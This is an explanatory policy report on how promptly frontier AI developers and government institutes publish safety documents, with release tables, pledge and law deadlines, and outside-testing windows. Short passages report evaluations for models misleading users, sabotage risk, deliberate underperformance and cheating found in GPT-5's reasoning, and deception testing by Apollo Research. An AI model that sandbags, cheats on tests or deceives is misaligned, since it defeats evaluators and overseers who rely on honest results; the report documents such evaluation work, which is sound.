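# When AI safety documents appear relative to the release of frontier models

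## Which safety documents are published about a frontier model, and what counts as late?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Some of these abilities could help a person break into a network or make a weapon, so developers test their models before release and publish part of what they find. A few governments run their own testing institutes. An international group of experts reviews research on the whole field about once a year.

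These groups work to different timetables, and so does a government deciding whether its ministries, schools or hospitals may use a new model. In practice, its officials need to be able to read the evidence before they have to decide. Judging whether they can requires knowing who writes each document and what access they have to the model. It also requires a fixed day to count from, which is harder to choose than it seems.

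### The developer's system card

A system card is a developer's public report on the capabilities, risks, tests and safeguards of one model, or of a few released together. The developer decides what goes into it and writes it with full access to the model, including early versions that no outsider sees. In the card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, for example, Anthropic (2025) reported pre-deployment safety tests, tests of how the models respond to requests that break the company's usage policy, and tests of the models as agents that write code or operate a computer.

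System cards can cover a wide range of topics. On its Transparency Hub, which summarises its system cards, Anthropic (2026) reports how even-handedly Claude Sonnet 5.5 treats political questions and how often it misleads users. According to the same summary, Anthropic treats the model as able to give significant help to someone with a basic technical background who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon, and deploys it with corresponding filters. The company says it assesses such catastrophic risks before release, so a system card can in principle be ready on release day.

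Some developers publish a shorter "model card". Google DeepMind's *Model cards* defines these as simple, structured overviews of how a model "was designed and evaluated". Fakier's *System Cards Go Hard*, a blog post for software developers, says a model card covers the model itself, while a system card covers the model as deployed, with its surrounding safeguards. These labels don't reliably indicate what a document contains. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared developers' documents and found a 17-page model card with eight pages on severe risks and half a page on outside testing, and another developer's 22-page technical report with nothing on safety evaluations (*Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2025). A developer could publish a report like the second one on release day, and so be on time, without giving a health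 ministry any evidence about safety.

### The government institute's evaluation

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests frontier models for the British government. It looks for abilities that could do large-scale harm, chiefly in chemistry, biology and cyberattacks, and also tests how well a model's safeguards hold and how far the model can act on its own. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written under the institute's old name, says that staff have concentrated on models likely to match or surpass the best then available.

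Good testing needs more access than a customer's account provides. The institute asks for a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch safeguards on and off and to train the model further, and regular talks with the developer's own testers. Only the developer can provide these before release. The institute's staff consider the science "too nascent" for an outside evaluation to certify a model as safe, so a government would be wrong to treat one of these evaluations as a permit.

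The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its primary role as "more or less the same" after the change. In September 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. The centre is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This report keeps the name CAISI, which appears on the centre's assessments up to the summer of 2026.

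CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, according to its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI as companies CAISI works with. CAISI also assesses foreign models, including GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

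UK AISI and CAISI both test some models before public release, so they can have results before they publish them. UK AISI aims to report its results to the developer before deployment, but a public report is a separate step with its own date. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of models that were still unreleased. That figure does not show how many of the evaluations have public reports.

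### The synthesis report

The third document is the *International AI Safety Report*, which world leaders commissioned at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 30 people write it, with guidance from over 100 experts, including a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The writers synthesise existing research, so they can cite a model only after someone else has studied it and written up the results. The report covers the whole field and does not fully evaluate any single model.

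Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) make no policy recommendations in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They present it as help with what they call the "evidence dilemma": a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave its public exposed. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The second concentrates on risks arising at the frontier of AI capability and leaves out bias, privacy and copyright, which the first covered. It therefore omits subjects that officials buying software for a benefits office would probably ask about first.

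### What "release" can mean

People usually call a safety document early or late relative to the model's "release", a word that can refer to at least six events.

A developer can announce a model without giving anyone access to it. In a staged release, the developer gives access to selected organisations first and to the public later. US policy now provides for this arrangement in an executive order of 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). Liu (2026) explains in *Strengthening EO 14409's Approach to Frontier AI Through Independent Assessment* that agencies use a classified threshold to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and that the order asks participating developers to give the government access for up to 30 days before the first release to "trusted partners". The government and these partners may therefore have access to a model before the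 public does.

Public release is the first day on which any member of the public can use the model, often under a label such as "preview" or "experimental". General availability is the later day on which the developer drops the label and offers full commercial support. Developers can tie the publication of safety documents to this later date. In the case that the Future of Life Institute recorded, the developer of a "2.5 series" promised its next detailed technical report only after the series became generally available. If lateness is counted from general availability, a report can be on time even after months of public use, and a model that never becomes generally available never has a report due. Google DeepMind notes, for example, that it released Gemini 2.0 Pro "as an experimental model only", and its list has no model card for it.

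Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is different because anyone can then download a copy and run it. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Once weights are public, a testing institute can start work without the developer's permission, but the developer cannot recall the copies if the tests go badly.

The last date is when the model becomes available in a given country. A company may open its service in one market before another, and a ministry may have to wait until an approved cloud provider carries the model. Governments can also change this date. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting Anthropic, according to the Financial Express, which cites the news agency UPI.

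Public release is the best of these events to count from, because from that day staff in any office where the service is available can paste documents into the model. Labelling the model a "preview" does not protect them. The other events still matter because each can set the day on which a particular government must decide.

Even when it is clear which event to date, the published dates can be imprecise or missing. Anthropic's Transparency Hub gives release dates only by month, leaving up to 30 days of uncertainty. Google DeepMind's list has a single column for the "published or updated date", and every dated entry is an update, so the list doesn't show when a card first appeared. Updates can also change a card's substance. In September 2025 Anthropic corrected wrong figures for one coding test in its Claude 4 card, which it had published in May. Measuring promptness requires the date of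 the first version, and an official relying on the card for a decision needs to know which version they are reading.

### Lag, age and margin

Three quantities keep these matters apart.

Publication lag = document date − public release date

Age of evidence = today − evidence cut-off

Decision margin = decision date − document date − reading time

The publication lag is negative when the document comes out before the model. The evidence cut-off is the date of the latest findings in a document. It always falls some time before publication because people have to write, check and approve the text. Reading time is the number of days officials need to study the document and take advice on it. Evidence is in time only if the decision margin is zero or more.

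This example, in which every name and date is invented, shows how far apart the three can be. A developer releases a model called Heron as a public preview on 2 March (day 0). Its system card appears the same day. A government testing institute publishes a report on day 28. A cloud provider approved for state use begins to offer Heron in the country of Norland on day 40, and the developer declares general availability on day 80. The table gives the number of days from each possible starting event to each document, with a minus sign where the document came first.

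| Document | From public release (day 0) | From national cloud access (day 40) | From general availability (day 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card (day 0) | 0 | −40 | −80 |
| Institute report (day 28) | +28 | −12 | −52 |

Only the first column of figures is the publication lag as defined above, and by that measure the institute's report was four weeks late. But it came out 12 days before any ministry in Norland could use the model and 52 days before the developer called the product finished.

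Neither side of that dispute helps Norland's health ministry, which must decide on day 40 whether hospitals may switch on Heron. If its officials need 10 days to read a report, the margin for the institute's report is 40 − 28 − 10 = 2 days. If they need 14 days, the margin is −2 and the ministry decides without the report, even though it was public before the cloud service opened. The system card, with 10 days of reading, has a margin of 30 days.

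A margin of zero or more is necessary but far from sufficient, because the margin doesn't measure how old a document's evidence is. Suppose the developer finished testing 10 days before release, while the institute included findings up to day 14. On day 40, the evidence in the system card is 50 days old and the evidence in the institute's report is 26 days old, so the document with the better margin has the older evidence. Suppose also that a synthesis report is published on day 20 with a cut-off 60 days before Heron's release. Its margin is 40 − 20 − 10 = 10 days, so it is in time by the formula, but it contains no findings about Heron because its evidence stops before the public could use the model.

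### Governments that read but do not test

A government with its own institute can narrow these gaps by asking its staff. A government without testers depends on what others publish and when, because it cannot check a developer's claims itself and has no agreement giving it access to a model without its safeguards, which UK AISI considers essential.

Building the capacity is a small expense by the standards of national budgets. The American centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story. Agreements with developers and experienced staff are probably harder to get than the money.

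A ministry that depends on other countries' institutes runs the risk that they will stop publishing. The same story, dated 8 November 2026, reported that the American centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun asking in August why it no longer released reports on particular AI systems. On 24 November the centre did release a draft for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "uplift" means the extra help that a person gets from a model. But a ministry cannot learn from testing guidance what tests found in the model it is about to buy. If no institute publishes on that model, the ministry has only the system card written by the company selling it.

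## Do developers publish safety documents on release day, as they promised?

The largest developers now usually publish safety documents on release day. Of the 20 releases listed below, 13 had a safety document on the day or earlier, and the most recent clearly late case was in the summer of 2025. Critics who accuse a company of breaking its promise by publishing late usually cite pledges from 2023 and 2024. Those pledges don't specify a publication day, though laws in California and New York do.

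### The timing words in the pledges and laws

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from leading developers, including Google and OpenAI. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised "red-teaming", in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, for all major public releases within scope. They also agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope", according to the text quoted by the newsletter Transformer. A model is in scope if it is "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a model that only equals its best rival needs no report.

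That clause commits developers to a report for each release but sets no deadline, so a developer that publishes three weeks after a release hasn't broken a dated promise. Critics can fairly reply that the deadline is implied, because the reports are supposed to include the results of adversarial tests of whether the model is fit to deploy, and a company that takes such tests seriously has the results before it deploys.

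The pledges made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 are no more exact. In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies promise to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, quote two further pledges from the same text: to be open about how they carry out safety evaluations, unless this would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial information, and to explain whether governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks. Developers did not all make the same promises. xAI signed at Seoul but not at the White House, and DeepSeek signed neither text.

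The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, was the first law to make release day the deadline for safety documents. It requires developers to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with, deploying" a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of an existing one. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Deploying means making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model doesn't count, but there is no exception for previews. In a staged release, the report is due when the first outside customers get the model, which can be weeks before public release.

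Every developer of such a model must state the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and give a way to contact the company. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card containing all this satisfies the law. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A short summary of those risks would comply even if it left out how often the model gets a drug dose wrong.

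A rule with nearly the same wording takes effect in New York on 1 January 2027. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* reproduces the clause, which requires publication "before, or concurrently with, deploying". The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under it. The duty to publish applies to every frontier developer that makes its models available in New York, but, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), not to companies that only use or host someone else's model.

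Developers that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) agree to give the EU's AI Office a Model Report "by the time they place a model on the market". They can take up to 15 business days longer if the office considers them to be acting in good faith and they submit an interim report without delay. The interim report must explain why the developer finds the risks acceptable and how the model changes the wider risk landscape. Developers can leave outside evaluators' reports for the full version, so the office may receive a developer's conclusion about three weeks before the evidence that would best test it.

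The office does not have to share any of this. Signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and the Code sets no deadline for publishing it. California's rules therefore give a European ministry that relies on public documents a firmer publication date than the EU's do.

### Twenty releases

The table below counts a model as publicly released even if people had to pay to use it. The document date is when the first system card, model card or equivalent report was published. Google DeepMind's list gives dates only for updates. If the latest update falls on release day, a card must have been public by then, so the table lists the lag as "0 or less".

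An asterisk marks a commonly reported date or page count that was not checked against the developer's own page. These figures need that check before they go into a procurement file. The months for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra come from Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an index of developers' disclosures. The date for Gemini 3.8 Flash comes from iClarified's *Google Launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* (2026), and the dates for GPT-5.3-Codex and the Fable 5 card come from OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards.

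| Model (developer) | Public release | First safety document | Lag in days | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 20 Jan 2025* | None; technical report without safety tests* | – | – |
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | 2 Feb 2025* | 25 Feb 2025* | +23 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 24 Feb 2025* | 24 Feb 2025* | 0 | About 40 pages* |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 27 Feb 2025* | 27 Feb 2025* | 0 | – |
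| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 Mar 2025 | 16 Apr 2025 | +22 | 7 pages |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 5 Apr 2025* | 5 Apr 2025* | 0 | Similar to Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 Apr 2025* | None | – | – |
| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | 16 Apr 2025 | 16 Apr 2025* | 0 | About 30 pages* |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 22 May 2025* | 22 May 2025* | 0 | About 120 pages* |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 Jul 2025* | 20 Aug 2025* | +42 | – |
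| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google) | 1 Aug 2025* | By 1 Aug 2025 | 0 or less | – |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 Aug 2025* | 7 Aug 2025* | 0 | About 60 pages* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 29 Sep 2025* | 29 Sep 2025* | 0 | About 150 pages* |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 Nov 2025* | By 18 Nov 2025 | 0 or less | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 17 Dec 2025* | By 17 Dec 2025 | 0 or less | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | 5 Feb 2026 | 5 Feb 2026 | 0 | – |
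| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 19 Feb 2026* | By 19 Feb 2026 | 0 or less | – |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | 9 Jun 2026 | −21 to +8 | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 2 Sep 2026 | By 2 Sep 2026 | 0 or less | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Sep 2026 | Day not fixed | Not fixed | About 28,000 words |

Among 20 well-known releases, safety documents appeared on time more often after Grok 4. Of the ten releases up to and including Grok 4, five had a document on release day, three had one late and two had none. Of the ten after it, eight had a document on time, and the dates for the other two are too vague to tell. The 20 releases are not a random sample, and all eight of the later on-time documents come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

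### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 as "experimental" and later called it a preview. In its announcement, Google claimed a clear lead on common benchmarks and, according to Transformer, did not mention safety. On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that model cards were "forthcoming". Google had still not published a card a week later, when Nolan and Kahn published their article.

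Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) followed on 16 April. It is seven pages long, and its only safety figures are five comparisons with an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, Google reports that automated tests of text answers found a violation rate 3.6 percentage points lower than the older model's, but it doesn't give the rate itself. Google also says it ran evaluations under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, but the card gives no results from them.

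Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, offered two explanations for the delay (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google might not have finished its safety tests, or it might have finished them but had a new policy of holding back results until every Google user had the model. The card gives some support to the second explanation, because Google writes in it that evaluations and red-teaming took place before release and dates the detailed benchmark results to March. Google could therefore have published most of the card with the model. But the card lacks results on severe risks, so we can't rule out the first explanation.

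In the same card, Google postponed its detailed technical report until the model became generally available and said a separate report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". A longer report appeared in late June, about three months after the public first had access to the model.

Under the EU Code, which did not yet exist, a deadline of 15 business days from 25 March would have fallen on 15 April, and Google would have had to provide an interim report in the meantime. Google released its card on 16 April, without an interim report.

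### The lawmakers' letter

In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the activist group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. The signatories called the delay in publishing the model card a "failure to honour" the commitments and "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They also complained that the card lacked substantive detail about external evaluations and that Google had refused to confirm whether the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model.

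In April, well before the letter, a Google spokesperson called any suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate". Google DeepMind replied to the letter in August, saying that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that its models undergo checks by UK AISI and other outside testers, "and Gemini 2.5 is no exception".

Google has the stronger argument about the publication date, since nobody at Seoul agreed to one. The lawmakers have a much stronger complaint about outside testing. Google promised at Seoul to explain how governments take part in its risk assessments, but in April it did not answer direct questions about this. It named UK AISI only in its August reply, five months after release, and included no findings.

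The signatories seem to have understood that the text was weak. They asked Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible, to publish evaluation reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the testers for each release and say exactly when they tested. SB 53, which California's governor signed a month later, meets the first request and goes further, because it treats a model as deployed once any outside party gets it for use. It also requires large developers to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved, but not to say when they tested.

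### Deep Research, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

Deep Research is an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI released it in early February 2025 without a system card, although it gave the newsletter Transformer some information about its safety testing when asked. The card came out 23 days later by the commonly reported dates, almost the same delay as Google's. OpenAI's delay attracted less attention, perhaps because the tool was at first available only to subscribers on its most expensive plan.

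OpenAI never published a system card for GPT-4.1. The company said the model was "not a frontier model", because its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, scored higher on many benchmarks. Kahn and Nolan point out that OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety evaluation had found certain risks below the company's threshold for withholding release. Without a new evaluation, outsiders could not know whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that threshold.

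The White House commitments did not strictly require OpenAI to publish a report for GPT-4.1, since they cover only models more powerful than the industry's frontier. California's SB 53 instead applies according to the computing power used in training, so a model can require a report even if its developer has a better one. Whether GPT-4.1's training exceeded the law's threshold of 10^26 operations is not public.

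Grok 4 has the longest measured lag in the table. xAI released it to paying subscribers on 9 July 2025 and dated its model card 20 August, 42 days later. xAI had made the same pledge as Google at Seoul.

Suppose the health ministry of Norland, an invented country, must decide on day 40 and needs 10 days to read a developer's safety document. A document with Gemini 2.5 Pro's lag leaves the ministry a margin of 40 − 22 − 10 = 8 days, and one with Deep Research's lag leaves 7. With Grok 4's lag, the margin is −12 days, and the ministry decides with nothing from the developer. A government on a slow timetable can therefore manage with a delay of about three weeks, but a document that late would be useless to a government whose staff already have the model on their laptops.

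### "It was only a preview"

Developers' main defence for a missing safety document is that the model is still a preview, or is only a minor version of a model already documented. Google used the preview defence when it tied publication of its technical report to general availability.

Calling a model a preview would be a reasonable defence for publishing its card late if the preview were a small trial with known participants. Gemini 2.5 Pro was available through Google AI Studio and Google Labs, with some limits on use, and neither the company nor the press gave a count of users. One reader commented under Transformer's article on the launch that they had been using the model "a lot in the past week" and were now wondering whether to continue. By the time the card appeared, Google was still calling the model a preview while making it widely available to US college students, a group of well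 over ten million people.

The preview label doesn't justify leaving the model open to the public for 22 days with no safety document. The label does tell users to expect faults and changes, and a developer may reasonably keep its longest report for the finished version, but these are reasons to publish a short document first and a fuller one later.

The argument that minor versions don't need full safety reports is harder to dismiss. Developers release updates often, and running a full set of safety tests on each would be wasteful if little had changed. Google told Fortune that it would publish its more complete safety report "once per model family". Bankston objected that versions fine-tuned for a purpose such as coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the original model.

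California's legislators dealt with this by requiring a report for any "substantially modified" version, but they let large developers define the term. Each large developer must describe in its published safety framework how it decides when a change is big enough to need disclosure, so officials can look up the rule the company wrote for itself.

Google's later practice undercuts its defence, because Google DeepMind lists separate cards even for small steps within one series. Its cards for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash were last updated on 21 July, 13 August and 2 September 2026. If those dates are close to the launches, a card for 3.7 Flash that came out 22 days late would have appeared after 3.8 Flash had replaced that model.

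### Promptness in 2026

Same-day publication now looks normal at OpenAI and Google. GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash all had a card by release day. Anthropic published promptly in 2025. The evidence for its one 2026 release in the table is consistent with prompt publication, but also with a lag of up to eight days.

For other developers, the public evidence shows only that the documents exist. Free Systems has read the model cards for 28 models from nine developers, including Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, xAI's Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Of the 28 models, 24 were released in 2026. DeepSeek's inclusion is notable because it released R1 in early 2025 without any safety tests. But Free Systems' index gives only the month of each release and no dates for the cards, so readers can't use it to detect a delay like Grok 4's.

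The evidence does not show a relapse with Gemini 3.5. Google DeepMind's list has a card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, last updated on 19 May 2026, and cards for the Flash-Lite and audio versions. If 3.5 Flash first became available to the public on 19 May or later, the lag was zero. There is no card for Gemini 3.5 Pro, but Google shelved that model, according to United Daily News' *Google unveils most advanced Gemini AI model* (2026).

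The case of Gemini 4 Argon is less clear. *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (Business Today, 2026) reports that Google announced the model on 30 September 2026, with restricted access at first. Google last updated the card on 13 October, so some customers may have had the model for up to 13 days without a card. It is equally possible that Google published a card on 30 September and revised it two weeks later. A gap before the card appeared might not matter for a publication lag counted from public release, but it could under SB 53, which counts from the first outside use.

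Promptly published safety documents have not become shorter, though growth is well documented only for Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's grew from about 40 pages for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 150 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven months later. OpenAI's grew from about 30 pages for o3 to about 60 for GPT-5. Free Systems puts the GPT-6 Astra document at 28,000 words, also about 60 pages at ordinary density. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was late but still contained fewer than 2,000 words. Meta's card for Llama 4 was prompt but about as thin, and experts criticised it for that.

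When a document runs to 150 pages, reading it takes up a significant part of a ministry's decision margin, particularly if officials need a specialist to point out the few pages that matter.

### Enforcement

As of November 2026, no regulator is publicly known to have penalised a developer for missing a publication date. The voluntary commitments had no enforcer, and the only pressure on Google in 2025 came from journalists, campaigners and the 60 lawmakers. All three late documents in the table predate SB 53, and New York's law is not yet in force.

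California's penalty is also small. Only the Attorney General can sue, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. Large developers by definition have annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum is less than 0.2% of one year's revenue. A fine of that size would hardly deter a company that expects to gain from launching a few weeks ahead of a rival. The penalty clause covers only large developers, although smaller ones have the same duty to publish on time.

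The rule may still have an effect because it also requires the developer to state the model's release date in the report. Anyone can then compare that date with the day the report went online, without asking the company. This should make a delay easy to prove if an attorney general ever brings a case.

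## How much testing lies behind a document published on release day?

A release-day deadline such as California's sets when a developer must publish, but not how long anyone must test beforehand. In most documented cases, outside testers had between three working days and three weeks with a frontier model before its release. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days (four weeks) of testing is appropriate for most systemic risks.

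### From handover to system card

Developers test their own models throughout training. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the company tested several snapshots, which are versions of the model saved during training. Some had no safety training, and the last was the version Anthropic planned to release.

Outside testers usually join near the end, when the developer gives them a near-final snapshot of the model, often with some safety filters switched off. The testers send their findings to the developer. Anthropic's staff then try to reproduce the findings, according to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI lets testers check its summary for errors but makes the final decision about what goes into the card. Google DeepMind's staff write the reports themselves from the testers' raw data. Testers may also need permission to publish separately. METR (2026), a non-profit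 that measures how well models can work on their own, needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team for its post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

All of this has to fit between handover and launch. According to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, OpenAI gave METR a first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, METR delivered preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. That left 22 days for the main tests and six for checking and writing up the results.

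If testers receive a model late and the launch date doesn't move, they have to do less testing. METR received a version of GPT-4.5 only a week before release and described the tests it ran as preliminary. If testers receive a model early, the developer may keep changing it after they test it. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, had access to two versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published two weeks later, notes that these versions "differ slightly from the deployed model". SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the released version, so the results that best describe the model customers use would come after the card.

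Developers' own staff run short of time too. Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 itself, "under time pressure", to fix the software that was testing it and to analyse the results. Anthropic considers the risk small in this case, but it warns that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. The company published the system card on release day, but its report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, one of the longer safety arguments behind the card, came out five days later, on 10 February 2026.

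### The documented testing windows

The table converts each window into weekdays, ignoring public holidays, for comparison with the 20 business days in the EU Code. miclchen drafted the compilation with an AI model and spot-checked it, so officials should check any figure that comes only from the compilation against the original system card. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 are the companies' own survey answers about the longest continuous access they gave any outside tester.

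| Model | Outside tester | Access or testing time | Weekdays | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (Feb 2025) | METR | 7 days | 5 | METR |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Mar 2025) | Not named | More than 3 weeks, up to 5 | 16 to 25 | Future of Life Institute |
| Grok 4 (Jul 2025) | Not named | More than 5 weeks | Over 25 | Future of Life Institute |
| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | METR | 3 weeks | 15 | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Sep 2025) | UK AISI | Access from 22 Sep, 7 days before release | 5 at most | Future of Life Institute |
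| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (Nov 2025) | METR | 2 weeks | 10 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days from 13 Nov | 6 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | CAISI | 1 week | 5 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | CAISI | 1 week | 5 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | Apollo Research | First access 12 days before release; length not stated | 8 at most | Anthropic |
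| GPT-5.5 (Apr 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Jun 2026) | METR | Not stated | – | METR |

No named tester in the table is known to have had 20 business days of access. METR came closest with GPT-5, which it first received exactly four weeks before release. It would have met the standard if its access had lasted until launch, but OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that no outside tester had more than three weeks of continuous access.

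Testing windows have not grown steadily since then. UK AISI had eight days to test Opus 4.5 and three working days to test its successor less than three months later. The latest window with known dates is SecureBio's in April 2026. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR lists the model versions and documents it received from OpenAI but not how long it had them.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 had the two longest testing windows, and their safety documents came out late. So a late document can have more outside testing behind it than one published on release day, if the companies' answers are right. Outsiders can't easily check those answers because neither company named its testers.

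The Future of Life Institute lists the version that outside testers received as "Preview 05-06". If that label is a date, they were testing a version from 6 May 2025, six weeks after the public first gained access to Gemini 2.5 Pro. In its answer, Google may have counted "pre-deployment" time from a later milestone than public release, in which case some of the weeks in the table fall after 25 March.

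### What four weeks would add

The EU Code's figure is guidance on what is normally appropriate, so a shorter window is not automatically a breach. miclchen quotes a similar figure from AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, which describes at least 20 business days as often necessary for substantially new systems.

According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), testers with one to three weeks of access can run existing tests, try basic attacks and find obvious weaknesses. They usually can't design new tests, build software that lets the model show its full ability, or repeat tests that failed for technical reasons. With longer access they can do these things and also run each test more often, which makes the results statistically firmer. The comparison assumes the same number of staff, so a large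 team with one week might achieve as much as a small team with three.

METR's experience with GPT-5 supports the argument. In Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, credits increased access and better testing methods for "a more meaningful evaluation" than with past models. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped it judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose and also exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist also gave METR more confidence that the measurements weren't misleading. For GPT-4.5, METR had a week of access, some technical information and only part of OpenAI's own test results. The improvement therefore came from more information as well as more time.

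Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that longer testing windows have drawbacks. Developers must assign staff to support the testers, releases may slip, and the model may change so much in 20 business days that the testers' version no longer represents it. Four weeks of testing, plus the six days that METR and OpenAI had for the remaining steps on GPT-5, would mean handing over the model 34 days before launch. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on Anthropic's card, thezvi puts the time between the company's releases at about a month or two. At that pace, outside testers would sometimes have to start on a new model just as the previous one was released.

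Even so, the commentary's objection to giving testers only days ("This is not enough time") seems right for a model with substantially new abilities. For a small update, an outside tester could reasonably repeat an existing set of tests in a week and look for changes.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research tests models for deception and for pursuing aims that their users didn't give them. Anthropic gave Apollo an early version of Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on Monday 26 January. The model launched on Thursday 5 February. According to miclchen, Apollo said it had less time for testing than the gap between those dates.

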